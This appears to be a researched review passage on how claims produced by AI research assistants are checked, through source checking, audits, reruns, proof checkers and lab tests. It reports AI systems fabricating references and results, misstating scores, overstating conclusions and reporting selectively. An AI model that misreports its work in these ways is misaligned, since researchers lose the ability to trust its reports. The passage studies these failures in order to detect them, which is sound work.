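*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by how much they can be trusted, with proof checkers first, then program tests and physical experiments, and a model's opinion last. A highly ranked check may still be irrelevant to a given hypothesis. For example, no proof checker can determine whether KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells. Developers had released code for 83% of the 24 systems the paper examined, but only 38% had the random seeds or run records that outsiders need to repeat a result.

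### Asking a model

The easiest check is to ask a model whether the proposal is correct. This can work for contradictions, such as a dose in nanomolar on one page and micromolar on another, because both statements are in the text. It works less well for facts. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Krumdick and colleagues in which model judges without reference answers agreed closely with human experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. This suggests that such judges would be less reliable on new hypotheses, because nobody yet knows whether those are correct.

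A second model helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two models each miss 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same errors. Models that learned from much the same literature probably fall somewhere in between.

Repeated criticism may not help either. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) cites work in which rounds of self-criticism raised the critic's scores without improving the text. It also cites work in which model reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still accepted it.

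### Checking a claim against its source

Source checking compares each claim with the text that is supposed to support it. For example, if the sentence "KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells and spares healthy ones because it blocks IRE1α" cites a laboratory report, the checker compares the sentence with that report.

1. The checker splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately. Here there are three: KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells, it spares healthy cells, and it does so by blocking IRE1α.
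2. It finds the passage behind each claim, usually by following the citation.
3. It compares the claim with the passage and labels the claim supported, unsupported or impossible to verify.
4. It corrects the text. If the report measured cell death but never tested the mechanism, the third claim has to go or become "possibly by blocking IRE1α".

Each step can fail. Splitting a claim carelessly can drop a condition such as "in cell culture", and a checker that reads only abstracts will miss support in a results table.

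*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* sorts records into supported, drifted and unverifiable, but reports the last two as a single rate. The combined rate therefore doesn't show how many claims have drifted, meaning that they no longer match their evidence and need correcting. Some unverifiable claims may be true but depend on papers that the system couldn't open without a subscription.

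Nguyen and Bagci used planted errors to test source checking in ScientistCrew, their system for writing papers from completed studies. One agent compares every sentence that has a citation with the cited paper's abstract, and another compares every claim with a list of what the study's data support. The researchers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper and broadened some claims beyond their evidence. The agents flagged all of these errors, with few false alarms.

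Errors that nobody had planted were harder to catch. Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single Claude Code agent. The numbers were nearly always right, but papers from both systems drew conclusions about wider classes of methods than the studies had tested. A study of logistic regression, for example, doesn't justify a conclusion about linear classifiers in general. Nguyen and Bagci then had ScientistCrew list what each study had not tested. With that list, the checking agent caught four of the five overreaching sentences instead of three. This is weak evidence of improvement because the difference is only one sentence, and the test used the same papers that had prompted the change.

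### Science One and its audit

Google's Science One checks sources while it writes. The system takes a computing problem whose solutions a program can score, searches for a better solution and writes a paper about it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes three safeguards.

Science One's first rule is that every reference must come from a record it has retrieved from Semantic Scholar. The system starts with a few papers, follows their citations and reads up to 100 full texts on a topic, so it doesn't need to write references from memory. This rule prevents fabricated references, but it doesn't help with missing ones, because the system can't cite a thesis or report that isn't in Semantic Scholar.

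The second safeguard is an outline in which every factual claim has an evidence tag pointing to a line in a log, score file or reference list. Ordinary code checks that the tagged item exists and that the main score is correct. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the system revises the outline until the problems are gone or further revision stops helping.

Finally, a claim verifier checks the finished text, because turning an outline into prose can introduce errors. It compares numbers with logs, citations with abstracts, and descriptions of methods with records of the experiments. A model then rewrites or removes any sentences that fail these checks.

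To test the result, Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems. The systems all used Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on the same five problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services.

| System | References to works that don't exist | Reported score reproduced | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
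| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

DeepScientist had the highest rate of fabricated references, 21%. Science One and AI Scientist had none, although the paper's summary describes Science One as the only such system. Both took their references from search results, while the two systems with the most fabricated references wrote them from memory. The audit is therefore good evidence for retrieving references, which other developers can do without adopting the rest of Science One. AutoResearchClaw's three errors were the same entry repeated in three papers, which gave a real work the wrong title.

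Google's researchers designed both Science One and the audit, which measures what they built the system to get right. They also had to adapt the rival systems to the tasks, and AI Scientist needed so many changes that they advise against comparing its result for whether methods matched code with the others. People confirmed every reference and score that the audit flagged, which guards against false alarms but not missed errors. Models judged whether methods matched code, and Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which even the best models found fewer than half of the real mismatches. The audit also didn't test whether the references supported the sentences that cited them.

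Google's public account of the audit misattributes an example. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) says that rival systems presented simple programs as sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers". According to the paper, Science One itself wrote that description, in its only paper whose method didn't match the code. The claim verifier had passed it.

Meng and colleagues also checked 639 numbers in Science One's papers against its experiment logs. Of these, 627 passed, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms. But the check allowed differences of up to 5%, so a paper could report 87.3% accuracy when the log recorded 84%. In machine learning, a gap of that size can determine which of two methods looks better.

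Exaggerated wording was harder to catch than wrong numbers. An automated reviewer accepted six of Science One's 15 papers, more than it accepted from any rival. It rejected others partly for phrases such as "near-optimal" that the verifier had let through.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can also flag a correct statement. In an October 2026 study, Woo and colleagues measured how often this happens in papers by three research systems, including their own, YouRA. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the papers for fabrications and other errors. Three people then examined 270 of the flags, 90 for each system.

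| Type of error flagged | Flags examined | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented description of the method | 102 | 92 (90%) |
| Faked experimental result | 85 | 64 (75%) |
| Mathematical error | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Citation to a work that doesn't exist | 62 | 32 (52%) |

The difference between the first and last rows may come from the evidence the models had. In the study's main scoring, the judges received each paper with its code, results and logs. A model can compare a description of a method with the code, but those files don't show whether a cited work exists. Science One's audit checked that by looking up titles in an index.

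If a system had automatically deleted every reference flagged as non-existent, nearly half of the deletions would have been unjustified. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flags confirmed as correct runs from about 39% to 64%, so the problem is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Obscure papers, which are the hardest to find in a search, may be especially at risk of wrongful deletion because a model is less likely to have learned that they exist.

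The human verdicts were not perfect either. A fourth person who reviewed 90 of the flags agreed with the first three on 69. The study also checked only statements that the models had flagged, so it doesn't show how many errors the models missed.

YouRA keeps a permanent record of its hypotheses, results and evidence, and reviews each paper against that record. After correcting for false alarms, Woo and colleagues estimated 317 errors for YouRA, 298 for AI Scientist version 2 and 429 for MLR-Agent, a simpler system. The difference between YouRA and AI Scientist could easily be due to chance. Model judges gave YouRA's papers higher overall scores, but the study doesn't show that YouRA's record-keeping produced fewer errors than AI Scientist's approach.

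### Databases and knowledge graphs

A program can check a claim against a curated database without interpreting papers, because specialists have already extracted and organised the facts. For example, to test the claim that KIRA6 acts only on IRE1α, the program could look up the compound's recorded targets. If a curator had entered the 2019 finding that KIRA6 also blocks the growth-signal receptor KIT, the check would refute the claim.

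In 2025, Co-Scientist's developers acknowledged that it needed better fact-checking and recommended cross-checking with outside tools, according to The Decoder. The system can now consult ChEMBL and UniProt, and Google's *Gemini for Science* offers researchers tools that query ChEMBL and PubChem, another chemical database. Database access allows claims to be checked, but it doesn't show how many false claims the system catches.

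On Xiong and colleagues' TruthHypo benchmark, GPT-4o's predictions were more accurate with a database of known relationships, but some hypotheses with well-supported reasoning were still wrong. Support for the reasoning helps in choosing between hypotheses, but it doesn't prove that any one of them is true.

A knowledge graph has the same limitation. It can confirm both halves of Swanson's argument about fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but it lacks the link between fish oil and the disease because that link is the new hypothesis. A checker that treats missing links as false would reject every discovery of this kind, and one that treats them as unknown would leave the main claim unchecked.

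Entries can also conflict, as with the published results on how strongly KIRA6 acts on KIT. A program can retrieve these results, but choosing between them requires understanding how the two experiments differed.

### Running the program again

Running a program can directly test a claim that depends on a computation. In one paper from Meng and colleagues' audit, AI Scientist reported a score of 25.39, but the solution it submitted scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the program. Rerunning the submitted code exposed the error, which a check that only searched the logs for 25.39 would have missed.

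In August 2026, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, presented an extension of Co-Scientist that runs experiments and writes papers. It has two reliability modules. One penalises fabrication and plagiarism when the system scores its own work. The other compares numerical claims with records of the code runs and removes those that don't match. Thirty experts wrote 450 reviews of 150 papers in a double-blind study. TechFeed reports these results:

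| Problem | Co-Scientist with the modules | Without the modules | Another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely fabricated data | 0% | not given | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | not given | 60% |

The fall from 46% to 4% is strong evidence that the modules work, because both figures come from versions of the same system. The exact rate is less certain. If each version wrote 50 of the papers, 4% would be two papers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

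The evidence on plagiarism is weaker. Schmidgall and colleagues state that the modules reduced it, but the figures in the table compare two systems that may differ in many other ways. Even with the modules, about one paper in six contained material close to plagiarism. The true share could be higher, since experts often fail to recognise copied ideas unless they search for the sources.

According to TechFeed, Schmidgall says two problems remain, selective reporting and descriptions of methods that don't match the code. This kind of check can easily miss selective reporting because it looks in the logs for numbers that appear in the paper, not for unfavourable results that the paper leaves out.

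A score can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. The extended Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system that beat six leading models on a benchmark. Three doctors then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. The system had a statistically significant advantage in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harmful answers.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a harder task, in which systems designed and ran their own experiments to test published claims. Its system scored about 9–13% higher for reliability than Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The gap was larger with human judges than with model judges, which suggests that experts notice subtle mistakes in method that models overlook.

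### Proposals have no results to check

The tests of Science One, ScientistCrew, YouRA and the extended Co-Scientist all examined finished papers, which come with data, code or logs. A proposal has references and reasons but no results yet, so a checker can test its claims about its sources but not its central prediction. The reduction in fabricated results from 46% to 4% therefore doesn't apply to proposals. TruthHypo comes closer to testing proposals, because it scores predictions against relationships that researchers published later.

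A system can go further by trying to prove its own hypothesis wrong, which researchers call automated falsification. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that the system must first find an observation that competing hypotheses would predict differently. For KIRA6, that means testing it on leukaemia cells that lack IRE1α, because another test on ordinary leukaemia cells could not show which protein is responsible for its effect.

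YouRA does something similar for machine-learning hypotheses. It divides each one into three to seven smaller hypotheses, some of which must pass a test before the work continues. If a test fails, the system first tries to repair the code, since a bug may have caused the failure. If that doesn't help, it redesigns the hypothesis or starts again with a new question. When Woo and colleagues turned off these redesigns and restarts, YouRA's average score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 4.20 to 3.08 out of 10. Model judges scored whole papers, so the scores don't show whether the hypotheses YouRA abandoned were false.

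Running many tests also raises the risk that a false prediction will pass by chance. If a system tests ten false predictions and each has a 5% chance of looking right by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the system then reports only the predictions that passed, a chance result will look like a discovery. Readers need to know how many tests the system ran to judge the result.

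### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a program can check the central claim directly. A model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the software tests every step, so a proof that passes can be trusted even though a model wrote it.

A proof checker verifies the formal statement, which may differ from the intended question. This mismatch affected many of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems. A proof checker also can't show that a result is new, so a formal proof of Erdős Problem 281 would not have revealed the two old theorems that imply the result.

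Mathematicians have not yet put every subject into a formal language. For proofs in ordinary language, Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a verifier model that reads them and returns any flaws for revision. The model's judgment is much less reliable than a proof checker. Experts rejected most of the answers to Erdős problems that had passed Aletheia's own filtering.

### What a laboratory experiment settles

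An experiment is the most direct check of a claim about a drug. *XScientist* (2026) summarises a rare case in which researchers tested several of Co-Scientist's previously untested ideas together, all of them proposals for leukaemia. Experts chose five candidate compounds, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The team used four leukaemia cell lines and a comparison line, and repeated the dose measurements in three independent experiments.

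Three out of five is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Experts chose the five, so the result depends on their judgement as well as on Co-Scientist's proposals. The tests used cells in a dish, so they can't show whether the compounds would help patients. They also can't show whether the compounds worked for the reason the proposals gave.

A negative result can be just as hard to interpret. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an experiment may fail because of the procedure, a reagent, an instrument or the analysis, even if the hypothesis is right. An assistant that drops an idea after one failure may therefore discard a good one, although attributing every failure to the equipment would prevent it from ever discarding a bad one.

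Results from automated laboratories still need interpretation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues for evaluating whether an instrument worked separately from whether a scientific conclusion is valid. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. The robots had produced materials, but Ding and colleagues note that critics later questioned how the lab had identified them.

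The extended Co-Scientist's experiments had similar gaps. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the system helped researchers make a layered material that resembled their target, but they have not confirmed its atomic structure. In a biology test, the system predicted the patterns that engineered bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical. According to the paper's abstract, the predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements, while TechFeed reports that three of four features matched. The system also already had data for conditions on either side of those tested, which made the task easier than predicting how an unfamiliar organism will behave.

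*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) offers a cheaper way to test how well assistants design experiments. It has 52 tasks based on records from real laboratories. An assistant proposes an experiment, and a simulated "twin" of the laboratory returns the readings. In one case, the real experiments had shown that a crystal under pressure became superconducting only in patches. A twin can test whether an assistant would discover such a detail, but testing a new hypothesis still requires a real laboratory.

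### The queue for experiments

Assistants have made hypotheses much easier to produce than to test. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These figures reflect the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog may include many ideas not worth testing. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

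Automation will relieve only part of the pressure. The extended Co-Scientist cut the time needed to develop a recipe for growing thin semiconductor films from days to minutes, but a person still had to load the samples. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, acknowledges that they are expensive and suit only some fields. Automation also doesn't make cells grow faster.

Quick checks are therefore most useful before an experiment begins. Suppose that a laboratory can test 20 of its 100 proposals, and that 30 of the 100 are flawed because they depend on a source that doesn't support them. If the laboratory chose at random, about six of its 20 experiments would test flawed proposals. Now suppose that a source check first catches 80% of the flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. Six flawed proposals and 63 sound ones would remain, so only about two of the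 20 experiments would test flawed proposals. The check would also reject seven sound proposals, but the laboratory would still have about three times as many sound proposals as it could test.
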